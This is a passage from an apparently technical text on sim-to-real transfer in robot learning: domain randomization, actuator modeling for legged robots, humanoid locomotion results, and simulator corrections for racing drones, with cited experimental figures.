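Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies, each with one quantity left unrandomized, and tested them on the arm. Success fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses (22 trials), 48% with fixed puck friction (27 trials), 29% with a fixed delay (17 trials) and 25% without sensor noise (12 trials). Fixing the delay and removing sensor noise both reduced success more than fixing friction did, even though friction might seem to be the main difficulty in pushing a puck. A simulator with perfectly regular timing and perfect sensors omits effects present on the real arm, so randomization here compensated for missing effects as well as incorrect parameters.

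In a last test, the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The simulator contained nothing like a packet of chips, but the packet mainly lowered the friction, and the policy's training had included low friction.

### The average and the worst case

Written out, domain randomization searches for the policy parameters θ that

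maximize the average of J(π_θ; ξ) over ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is a full list of simulator parameters, J(π_θ; ξ) is the return of policy π_θ in the simulator with those parameters, and p is the distribution the engineer chose. The formula has no term for the real system, so the engineer can include knowledge of that system only through the choice of p.

Worst-case training maximizes the policy's lowest return anywhere in the range, instead of its average return. Suppose one simulated table in ten is slippery. A fast push scores 10 on ordinary tables and 0 on slippery ones, while a gentle push scores 7 on both. Randomization favors the fast push because its average is higher, 9 against 7. Worst-case training produces the gentle push, which scores 3 points less on ordinary tables but avoids total failure on slippery ones. A policy with memory might tap the puck first to find out whether the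 table is slippery, then choose the better push.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method for finding the worst case, in which a second policy learns to apply disturbances that destabilize the first. They note that training on the lowest-return simulators in a set has a similar effect. Worst-case training is more sensitive to carelessly chosen ranges than training on the average, because one unrealistic simulator can determine the whole result but barely changes an average over thousands.

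### How engineers choose the ranges

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. *Physical AI* warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it. Peng and colleagues drew friction values evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 5, so half fell below about 0.7. If they had drawn evenly on a linear scale, only about 12% would have fallen below 0.7, and the policy would have trained mostly on extremely rough surfaces.

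For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also advises against implausible combinations of parameters, which may teach a policy to ignore differences that matter. For camera-based policies, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that randomizing camera position and table height improved success on real robots more than randomizing backgrounds, lighting or clutter, though randomizing everything together worked best.

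In 2019, OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. The method widens the range of each parameter whenever the policy performs well enough within the current one, so training moves from easier simulations to harder ones. This removes some guesswork, but the ranges grow according to what the policy can handle and may not match real conditions. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a different approach, in which an algorithm estimates the best ranges from recorded real data and can partly compensate for effects that the simulator lacks.

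More recently, engineers have used language models that accept images to estimate physical properties. In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-5 photographs of an object and asked for its center of mass and an uncertainty. Like a randomization range, the answer describes a distribution, but the robot uses it while working instead of during training. The policy takes the center of mass as an input, and ten small networks also estimate it from how the object has moved. The system averages the two estimates, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty. If the language model's estimate is 2 cm above the middle, give or take 2 cm, and the networks' estimate is 5 cm, give or take 1 cm, the combined estimate is 4.4 cm. Before the robot touches the object, the networks have little information, so the language model's estimate dominates.

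Wang, Tian and colleagues tested this on a real arm pushing a T-shaped block with a hidden weight. Compared with ordinary domain randomization, success rose from 79% to 100% with the weight at the bottom and from 23% to 57% with it at the top. The gains are large, but the last figure is 57.14% before rounding, or four sevenths, which suggests a small number of trials.

### What wide ranges cost

Randomization ranges can be too narrow or too wide. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), walking policies trained with medium ranges had the smallest root-mean-square error in forward speed, at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.35 for narrow ranges and 0.27 for wide ones.

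Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, measured the trade-off for a one-eighth-scale race car on a 17-metre track. They fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of recorded driving. In training, they multiplied parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, and they evaluated each resulting policy over 20 laps. As they randomized tire friction more, lap times tended to rise, but the car strayed less far off the track. Randomizing every parameter of the car model led to slower laps and more straying than randomizing friction alone.

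The car researchers chose a standard deviation of 0.02 for friction, which keeps it within about 4% of the measured value in 95% of runs. The puck's friction varied fifty-fold. A policy with eight seconds to push a puck into place has time to correct an initial error about friction, but a policy driving a car at the limit of its grip does not. On the real car, the chosen policy averaged 5.77 seconds a lap, compared with 5.80 for a controller that repeatedly re-planned its path using the same car model and 5.94 for an expert human driver. The policy's lead over the planning controller is smaller than the normal variation between laps.

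Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the racing policy's caution to its lack of memory. It could not estimate the track's friction, so it had to drive in a way that suited every friction value it might meet. A policy with memory might need less caution over the same range of friction.

Widening the range of a randomized parameter does not add an effect that the simulator lacks. When the researchers left the lag of the motor and steering out of the simulator, the policy took about a second longer per lap on the real car. Randomizing the strength of simulated gusts also does not correct errors in how they vary over time. The packet of chips was a lucky case because its effect resembled a change in a parameter that the simulator already had.

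### Handling objects in 2025 and 2026

A puck on a flat table is easy to simulate. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that most useful manipulation is harder. Walking policies transfer well because the floor doesn't move. A policy that swings a hammer depends on all the forces between hand and handle, and if the simulator gets these slightly wrong, the policy can learn a grip that fails in reality. Ropes and half-full glasses are harder still, and Lee doubts that anyone can simulate them well enough for training. *ConCent* (2026) specifies that the simulator has to reproduce when, where and how contacts occur, and how forces and motions develop at each contact.

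Some recent hardware results are better than this argument suggests. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation for four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg and meshing gears, with tolerances between 0.1 and 1 millimetre. On a real arm the policies succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, 2.7 percentage points below their success rate in simulation. The method relies on joint angles, which mean nearly the same thing in simulation and on hardware, unlike camera images and force readings. Before training the policy, the researchers trained a network to predict the arm's joint movements from changes in the images and forces. Lighting and constant sensor offsets do little to predict joint movement, so the network learned to ignore them. The researchers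 also randomized the physics when training the policy.

Contact is not always the main obstacle to transfer. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid robot trained only in simulation walked to objects and grasped them with 73.3% success on hardware. Replacing the pretrained network that processes its camera images with another lowered success from 67% to 42% in simulation and reduced full-task success on the real robot to zero. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports almost no gap for a flexible arm, though the arm failed about a quarter of the time in both settings. In simulation, it succeeded in 73% of attempts at both grasping and pressing a switch. On hardware, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at grasping and 18 of 23 at pressing the switch.

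Another approach is to rebuild the robot's actual workplace in simulation. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns a single video into a simulated scene in which objects can move and collide, using a vision-language model to assign their mass and friction. It then varies the objects, layouts and tasks. A policy trained only on this simulated data succeeded 99% of the time at putting a real pot on a stove. Another, trained on real robot data and then on simulated demonstrations, reached 100% at stacking dishes. Success rates were much lower when the real scene differed from the rebuilt one. On new layouts of a marker-storing task, a policy whose simulated data came only from the exact replica never succeeded, and adding varied layouts to the data raised the success rate to only 16%. In a separate test, general-purpose policies attempted real tasks left out of the simulated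 training. The best succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 26% for an existing policy without that training.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) bears on Lee's doubts about ropes. The company reports that robots trained entirely in rebuilt simulations ran five tasks for an hour each without human intervention, including plugging in cables and routing a power cord around a refrigerator. The company's own demonstrations show that simulated training can work for some flexible objects, but it gives no success rates.

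Engineers can also mix simulated and real data. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped object using camera images. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error. With 10 real demonstrations, a policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real trials, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised it from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data.

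To control the model error exactly, the same researchers replaced reality with a second simulator. More simulated data improved performance up to a plateau, and only more "real" data raised that plateau. According to the curve they fitted, doubling the simulated demonstrations cut the error in the policy's actions by about 18%, and doubling the "real" ones cut it by about 33%. Correcting the physics improved success by 15.5%, but making the images match perfectly lowered it slightly. The two simulators' physics required different actions, so the policy needed a visual cue to tell which one it was in. When the researchers gave it an explicit label instead, matching the images no longer reduced success.

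*SARI* (2026) trains policies on real demonstrations of contact and simulated demonstrations of the approach to the object. The real demonstrations covered two of six object positions, while the simulated ones covered all six. At the other four positions, the policies succeeded 81% of the time with a book and 75% with a button, but only 44% with a tissue, 28% with a lamp and 25% with a drawer.

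## Legged robots and the motors that simulators idealize

In the puck experiments, a policy trained with a fixed delay between commands did worse on the real arm than one trained with fixed puck friction. Timing also matters for legged robots, which may fall if their joints push too late. Simulators model the legs themselves fairly well, because stiff links on good bearings move much as textbook mechanics predicts. The larger errors come from the actuators, the units of motor, gears and electronics that drive the joints, because a simple simulator applies any requested torque (turning force) instantly and in full.

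### One control step, from command to torque

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with three actuators in each leg. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies that send every joint a target angle 200 times a second. A controller in the joint converts each target into a desired torque in newton-metres (Nm), with angles in radians:

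desired torque = 50 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

If the joint is at rest and the target is 0.2 radians away, the desired torque is 10 Nm. An idealized simulator applies 10 Nm to the leg in that instant. On the robot, several things have to happen first:

1. The command travels through layers of software and communication hardware.
2. A second controller converts the desired torque into a desired motor current.
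3. A third controller sets the voltages that drive this current through the motor.
4. The motor turns a set of gears, which lose some torque to friction.
5. The gears wind up a spring, and the spring's deflection produces the torque at the joint.

The spring protects the actuator from impacts and makes the torque measurable, but it also adds a lag that depends on the size of the motion, so no single delay setting can reproduce it.

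Even a constant delay causes sizable errors. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted a delay of 7.5 milliseconds to a heavier version of ANYmal, which is one and a half control steps at 200 commands a second. A target angle moving at 12 radians a second, the top joint speed in the 2019 experiments, shifts by 0.09 radians in that time. A torque computed from the old target is then off by 4.5 Nm, more than a tenth of the 40 Nm maximum.

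### A neural network in place of the motor

Hwangbo and colleagues first tried to model the actuator by hand. They combined the real actuator's controller code with measured parameters, then tuned delay, damping and friction for more than a week. They also trained a neural network, the actuator network, on recorded data to predict the torque.

To collect the data, the researchers moved the robot's feet along wave-shaped paths at 1 to 25 cycles a second, so that the feet kept touching and leaving the ground, and pushed the robot by hand. They recorded each joint's position error, speed and measured torque 400 times a second. Because they recorded 12 identical actuators at once, they collected over a million samples in less than four minutes. They needed a wide range of frequencies because networks trained on a narrower range made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

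For each joint, the network takes in the joint's position error and speed at three times (now, 10 milliseconds ago and 20 milliseconds ago) and outputs the torque. The short history helps because the sensors do not report the actuator's internal state, such as the motor's own speed, so the network has to infer it from recent motion.

In training, the policy chooses target angles, the actuator network converts them into torques, and an ordinary rigid-body simulator computes how the legs move. The networks took up about half the computing time, but the simulation still ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The average torque errors were:

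| Motor model | Error on held-out recordings | Error while trained policies ran on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal motor | 3.55 Nm | 5.74 Nm |
| Actuator network | 0.74 Nm | 0.97 Nm |

Both models were less accurate for the trained policies, which moved the joints in ways that the original recordings did not fully cover.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies in the same way with each motor model and ran them on ANYmal. Those trained with the ideal motor and the hand-built model fell before completing a single step, their limbs shaking violently. Training had included random variation in the robot's masses and dimensions, but this evidently did not make up for the wrong motor model. The hand-built model's failure is more surprising because it did include delays, though it represented them incorrectly.

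The policy trained with the actuator network walked for five minutes without failing. Its average speed was off by 2.2% on the real robot, 1.1 percentage points more than in simulation. When commands changed at random every two seconds, its average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller. A separate policy for fast running reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on hardware, up from the previous hardware record of 1.2. A third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, after the researchers relaxed a limit on joint speed.

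Not every robot needs such a network. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes an earlier transfer to Minitaur, a small quadruped whose motors drive the legs without gears, so a formula could describe them accurately. The accurate motor model and the simulated delay both mattered, and when the model error was too large, training with random disturbances could not make up for it. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that another real quadruped walked using policies trained without randomized dynamics. It also reports that randomization was not enough for a successful transfer when the joint controller was stiff or the policy did not receive the robot's velocity.

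### Fitting 49 parameters instead

Training the original actuator network requires torque sensors, which many robots lack. Bjelonic and colleagues replaced the network with a small set of physical parameters that they could fit from joint angles alone. Each joint has four parameters (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the angle reading) and all joints share one delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 49. To fit them, the researchers hung the robot in the air, swung all its joints at gradually rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and recorded the angles. In simulation, 4,096 copies replayed the same commands with different parameter values, and an evolutionary search refined the values that best reproduced the recorded angles. The search took 10 to 24 hours.

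As with the block pushed across a table, recorded motion cannot determine every parameter. Leaving friction and delay aside, a joint obeys

I × acceleration + d × speed = P × (target angle − angle) − D × speed

where I is inertia, d is damping, and P and D are the gains of the joint controller. Doubling all four leaves the motion unchanged, so no recording of angles can tell the two versions apart. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore take P and D as known and fit the rest.

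For a single motor on a test stand, the fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare rotor and within 15% with a weight attached. But on Tytan, a complete quadruped, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was about four times the value expected from the single motor. Measurements of an isolated motor may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in the robot, and Bjelonic and colleagues consider it critical to use recordings of the whole machine.

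With the fitted parameters, they trained policies for three quadrupeds without randomizing the robots' dynamics, though they still varied the ground friction and pushed the simulated robots. They also used the method on ten more robots. The total energy ANYmal used per unit of weight and distance fell by 32% compared with earlier methods. Some of this saving may come from a new reward that penalizes electrical losses, because they introduced it together with the new motor model.

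*Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) compares the two approaches on one robot. Adding measured friction and delay to the simulator brought the simulated joint motions much closer to the real ones, and an actuator network brought them closer still. Torque errors remained with both, partly because the robot estimates torque from motor current and the conversion changes with temperature. Some of the apparent model error may therefore be measurement error.

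Engineers can also change the motor's behavior to match the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a control layer that makes each real joint respond like its simulated counterpart, and demonstrates it on an arm, a robot with wheeled legs and a walking humanoid. The paper also notes that most successes with motor modeling involve motors with low gear ratios, which already behave almost like ideal ones.

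### Sprinting at the voltage limit

Even these motors stop resembling ideal ones at high speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the faster it turns, the less voltage is left to drive current, and torque depends on current. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, built this limit into a simulator for a 36.5-kg quadruped. Their motor equations are

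v_q = R·i + N·ω·ψ

v_d = −N·ω·L·i

torque = (3/2)·N·ψ·i

where i is the current, ω the motor speed, R the resistance, L the inductance, ψ the strength of the magnets and N the number of pole pairs. The supply limits the combined voltage, so v_d² + v_q² cannot exceed a fixed maximum squared.

Simplified motor models omit v_d. This is harmless at low speed, but v_d grows with speed and current. If it reaches 60% of the maximum voltage, only 80% is left for v_q, the part that produces torque, while the simplified model would still allow 100%. Tao and colleagues also reduced the simulated torque at high currents, where the motor's iron saturates and each additional amp adds less torque.

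In comparison runs on the same robot, a policy trained with the full motor model reached 12.4 metres per second. One trained with the simplified model reached 11.7, and one trained without a limit linking torque to speed reached 11.0. The last policy was presumably the slowest because it relied on torque that the real motors could not supply. The robot's best speeds were 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors.

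### Correcting a humanoid's commands

For humanoids, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used a learned correction that covers more than the motors. They trained policies to copy human movements, ran them on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, and recorded the results with motion-capture cameras. A second network then learned to adjust the commands inside the simulator until the simulated robot moved like the recorded one:

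next state = simulator(state, command + correction(state, command))

For example, if the real motors are too weak for a jump, the correction weakens the simulated leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The researchers then trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the retrained policy without the correction.

They first tested the method using two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. When they replayed recorded commands for a quarter of a second, the average position error was about 20 mm with or without the correction. Over one second, it was 81 mm without the correction and 38 mm with it. Fitting parameters instead left an error of 78 mm, but the fitted parameters were masses, a center of mass and controller gains, not motor friction or delay. The comparison is therefore little evidence about the method of Bjelonic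 and colleagues.

On hardware, correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motions, but performing the motions overheated the motors and broke two robots. So Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a one-legged balancing pose that was not among the recordings. These gains are useful, but they come from two motions on one type of robot, and the hardware test compared the method only with the uncorrected policy.

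Such evidence makes it hard to rank the remedies. In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) object that nobody could tell which components were essential, because researchers had tested their methods on different robots. Kim and colleagues therefore compared techniques on a single humanoid, controlling other variables to isolate the effect of each. They tested randomized dynamics, past states as an input, simulated sensor flaws (noise, bias and delay), the choice of other inputs, random perturbations and network size. The essential components may still differ between robots, since ANYmal could not take a step without a good motor model but other quadrupeds could.

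*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* proposes a remedy that does not require knowing the exact motor error. During training, the simulator perturbs the joint torques by amounts that depend on the robot's state. These perturbations can therefore imitate effects that change with speed or posture, which a randomly drawn constant cannot. The resulting policies were more robust to model errors absent from training.

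### How reliably walking transfers now

Training in simulation and then running the policy on hardware is now the usual way to make a two-legged robot walk, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review that adds that the transfer still takes considerable effort. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) shows how far it has come. Its researchers put a single policy on seven different humanoids without further training, and every robot completed its tasks. They also commanded each robot to walk at 0.6 metres per second for ten seconds, five times, and compared its average speed error with the simulated one:

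| Robot | Error in simulation (m/s) | Error on hardware (m/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, 23 joints | 0.051 | 0.065 | 27% |
| Unitree G1, 29 joints | 0.047 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Booster T1 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 33% |
| Fourier N1 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 45% |
| Agibot X2 | 0.061 | 0.098 | 61% |
| Unitree H1-2 | 0.065 | 0.117 | 80% |
| Dobot Atom | 0.063 | 0.131 | 108% |

The last two are full-size humanoids, and the researchers attribute their larger gaps to higher gear ratios and more play in the joints. Size alone cannot explain the gaps, because the N1 and X2 are about as big as the G1.

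Policies that use a depth camera now also transfer to difficult terrain. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a G1 humanoid succeeded in all 10 trials on stepping stones and in 9 of 10 each on stairs, gaps and beams. Nine successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The gap in the real test was 0.8 metres wide, while the hardest gaps in simulation were 1.8 to 2 metres. *ParkourFormer* (2026) reports 20, 19 and 16 successes in 20 trials on three indoor courses that combine stairs, gaps and slopes, but gives no success rates for outdoor terrain.

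Motors still cause problems during development. *AGILE* (2026) describes five humanoid tasks that all transferred to hardware, and lists the main causes of failure during development as poor motor models, poor contact models and policies that produced motions too aggressive for real actuators. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026), a policy with stiffer joint control completed the same motions on hardware as a softer one, but its ankles oscillated more. While the robot crouched, average torque was almost the same for both policies, but peak torque was 75.2 Nm with the stiffer policy and 54.5 Nm with the softer one. Strong feedback tolerates less delay, as with the lagging machine in the control example.

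### Why walking transfers better than many other tasks

Walking policies receive frequent feedback. A robot whose steps last half a second gets about 100 commands per step at ANYmal's control rate, so the policy can respond to a torque error soon after it changes the robot's motion. The feedback rate a policy needs depends on the task. Hwangbo and colleagues trained the policy for getting up at only 20 commands a second, and it performed as well on hardware at that rate as at 100 a second. The joints move slowly in that task, and the researchers note that walking often needs a much higher rate.

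The goal also tolerates error. The Dobot Atom's speed error of 0.131 metres per second adds up to 1.3 metres over ten seconds, which would be a failure if the robot had to reach a door handle but hardly matters if it only has to keep walking. This tolerance shrinks on terrain where the feet must land in particular places. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), two versions of a humanoid policy crossed a deep gap in nearly every simulated run, but on hardware the first succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the second in 3. Their scores on a measure of landing area had already differed in simulation, at 0.84 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The second version apparently landed with little of its foot on solid ground, which was enough in the simulator but left no margin for a real robot's errors.

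Finally, engineers can measure the main effect missing from simulations, the behavior of the actuators, in minutes and without much risk to the robot. The measurements remain useful on any terrain because the motors are part of the robot. Policies for handling objects lack this advantage because engineers have to measure each new object. Actuators change with wear, but ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months, even after the researchers installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

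Recordings are less helpful when the robot fails before producing useful data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) adjusts a simulator until its joint readings have the same statistics as those from hardware. In tests on the humanoid Digit, the original policy could not walk backwards at all, so the recordings ended in falls. A robot can fall in many ways, and many unrealistic changes to a simulator also make the simulated robot fall, so a good match did not reveal what was wrong. Policies trained further in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way as the original.

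## Racing drones at the limit of their motors

A walking robot that loses a little torque can usually make up for it with the next step, but a racing drone often has no spare thrust to correct an error, because the fastest way around a course uses all the thrust its motors can produce. The same model error therefore does more harm the closer a policy flies to that limit.

### Why full thrust leaves no room for correction

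A quadcopter's four rotors all push it in the same direction, toward the top of its frame. To accelerate sideways, it has to tilt, and to tilt it speeds up the rotors on one side and slows those on the other. The same four motors hold the drone up, turn it and correct its errors.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced drones with a maximum thrust of about 4.1 times their weight. Suppose such a drone makes a level turn at 20 metres per second. Part of the thrust holds the drone up, which leaves a sideways acceleration of √(4.1² − 1) = 3.98 times gravity, or 39 m/s². Ignoring drag, the tightest turn has a radius of 20²/39 = 10.3 metres. If the real thrust is 10% lower than in simulation, the minimum radius is 11.5 metres, and a quarter turn ends 1.2 metres too wide. A drone aiming for the centre of a gate 1.5 metres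 across would miss the gate. No policy could prevent this once the turn has begun at that speed, because the motors are already at their maximum.

A policy that planned the turn with 80% of full thrust would fly a radius of 13 metres and take about 0.2 seconds longer. It could then make up the missing 10% by opening the throttle.

Several effects that hardly matter in slow flight reduce this reserve at racing speed. Part of the drag grows with the square of speed, and a rotor's thrust depends on how fast and at what angle the air meets its blades. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) added both effects to their simulator after recording faster flights. Delay also matters more, since a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 40 milliseconds. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, so the motors turn more slowly for the same command. Thrust is roughly proportional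 to the square of rotor speed, so a 5% drop in rotor speed reduces thrust by about 10%, enough to cause the missed gate above.

### Planned trajectories against a learned policy

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods, which compute commands from an explicit model of the drone. For the learned policy, they measured the drone's parameters and delay and put both into the simulator. They randomized the drag and the relation between throttle and thrust, which are hard to measure.

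The policy commands a total thrust and three rotation rates, as human pilots do, and a faster controller on the drone turns these into motor commands. If one motor is weaker than in the simulator, the gyroscope detects that the drone is rotating too slowly, and the controller speeds the motor up. The policy therefore does not need an exact model of each motor. However, the gyroscope does not detect a shortfall in total thrust, which is a good reason to randomize the relation between throttle and thrust.

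The first optimal-control method, trajectory tracking, spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance, including where the drone should be at every moment, and then steers to that schedule. The second, contouring control, follows a path without a fixed schedule. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in that model with added delay and random variation in drag and thrust, then in a more accurate aerodynamic simulator, and finally on a real drone:

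| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Accurate simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest lap in the simple model but transferred worst, crashing immediately after launch on the real drone. Earlier researchers had made it reliable by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver, which raised the lap time to 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had also needed a slower setting to fly reliably, with a lap time of 5.8 seconds.

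The advantage of reinforcement learning came from the objective it was given, not from better optimization. When Song and colleagues trained a policy to follow the planned trajectory, it failed in the accurate simulator, just as the optimal controller did. A policy rewarded for progress towards the next gate passed every gate there, even without randomization. They argue that a schedule becomes harmful once the drone falls behind it, because catching up may require a maneuver that the drone cannot perform. A policy rewarded for progress can continue from wherever the drone is and lose a little time. It also flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left some room for position errors even when the drone had no thrust to spare.

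On a more powerful drone, with thrust up to 12 times its weight, a policy trained the same way completed all 15 of its test laps. The drone reached 108 km/h and at times used full throttle. In one run, an old battery lost more voltage than the others and lengthened the lap time, but the drone did not crash. In June 2022 the policy also beat the lap times of three champion pilots, though it had the advantages of a shorter reaction time and a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

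### The comparison with equal tuning

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that some published comparisons have exaggerated the advantage of learning. Researchers typically train a policy on the exact task but tune the classical controller by hand, often while the drone hovers, and give it no information about the upcoming path. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both kinds of controller the same objective, practice task and preview of the path. Their classical method was geometric control, a fixed formula that computes thrust and torque from the errors in position and angle. They tuned its eight adjustable numbers with an automatic search.

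In simulation, the position error on curved paths was 11.9 cm for the learned policy and 15.8 cm for the geometric controller. The policy recovered faster from a large initial error, but the geometric controller eventually settled closer to the path. The choice of controller mattered most when time was short. When a simulated drone with an arm had 1.1 seconds to get into position to catch a ball, it caught every ball with the learned policy but only 37% with geometric control. With two seconds, it caught nearly all of them with either. These results do not contradict those of Song and colleagues, because racing is more like the 1.1-second task and because Song and colleagues compared against different classical methods.

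Kunapuli and colleagues then tested what happens when training leaves out the lag and limits of the motors. These are the position errors in a simulator that includes both:

| Controller | Optimized without motor lag and limits | Optimized with them |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 86 cm | 16 cm |
| Geometric control | 23 cm | 18 cm |

The learned policy had a smaller error than the fixed formula when the motor model was good, but a far larger one without it. A neural network can learn maneuvers that work only if the motors respond instantly, whereas a fixed formula with eight numbers has little room to do so. This would be the selection effect described earlier, but the experiment does not isolate the cause and covers only simulated drones.

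### Which wrong numbers matter on a real drone

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, did similar tests on hardware, using a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter. They measured four of its parameters and trained policies with the measured values. Then they trained others with one parameter deliberately set 30% too high, with and without randomization of up to 30% either way. With the measured values and no randomization, the drone flew a figure-eight at up to 1.6 metres per second with an average error of 2.8 cm. The other policies had these errors on the same path:

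| Parameter | Measured value, randomized | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.6 cm | Failed | Failed |
| Resistance to rotation (inertia) | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor lag | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |

Randomizing a well-measured parameter made the error larger in every case. Randomization helped only when the thrust coefficient was wrong. It did not help when the mass was wrong, even though the randomized range, 0.91 to 1.69 times the measured mass, included the right value. A lack of spare thrust may explain this. The Crazyflie's thrust limit in these experiments was about 1.6 times its weight, so the heaviest simulated drones could not have hovered, and part of the training would have been spent on an impossible task.

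The gap also grew with speed, from 1.4 to 2.7 cm. On figure-eights with top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 metres per second, the average errors were 0.2, 0.6 and 2.4 cm in simulation and 1.6, 2.8 and 5.1 cm on the drone. These speeds are about a tenth of those in a race.

In simulation, a policy can jump from full thrust to none between one command and the next without ill effect, but on a real drone this may cause instability. Chen and colleagues found that the best remedy was to penalize the difference between successive commands. On the fastest figure-eight, this gave the 5.1 cm error above, compared with 31 cm when they capped the commands instead. Some of the fast flights failed with a weaker penalty, while a stronger one made the drone less agile, so it followed the path less accurately. The researchers also found that collecting more simulated experience before each update of the network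 improved real flights even after the simulated results had stopped improving.

### Swift: correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

For Swift, the racing system of Kaufmann and colleagues, the researchers learned corrections to the simulator from flight data. Swift differs from the drone of Song and colleagues in that it races without motion capture. It estimates its position from an onboard camera and motion sensors, and those estimates drift when fast flight blurs the images. The simulator therefore needed residual models of both the drone's motion and its perception. The procedure was:

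1. Train a first policy in simulation for 100 million steps.
2. Fly it on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture steers the drone during these runs, while the onboard system records its own estimates.
3. Subtract the true position, velocity and orientation from the onboard estimates to get the perception errors, and compare real accelerations with simulated ones to get the errors in the dynamics.
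4. Fit a model to each set of errors and add both models to the simulator.
5. Train the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, then race it using only the onboard estimates.

The errors in the dynamics were nearly the same whenever the drone was in the same situation, so a simple lookup was enough:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + average error at the five most similar recorded moments

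The perception errors were more random. Kaufmann and colleagues modeled them with Gaussian processes, which describe a probability distribution over smooth curves. The simulator can draw a new pattern of drift from this distribution, and the drift stays consistent over time. Independent noise at each step would largely cancel out, as it would in a model of wind gusts.

The lookup contained only 800 to 1,000 samples from one track, so it was very unlikely to be a general model of the drone, but Swift raced on the same track and did not need one. A second round of data collection and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

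The underlying simulator already included a battery model, aerodynamic forces fitted to flight data and a copy of the drone's low-level controller that predicted motor commands to within 1%. The researchers did not randomize the drone's dynamics.

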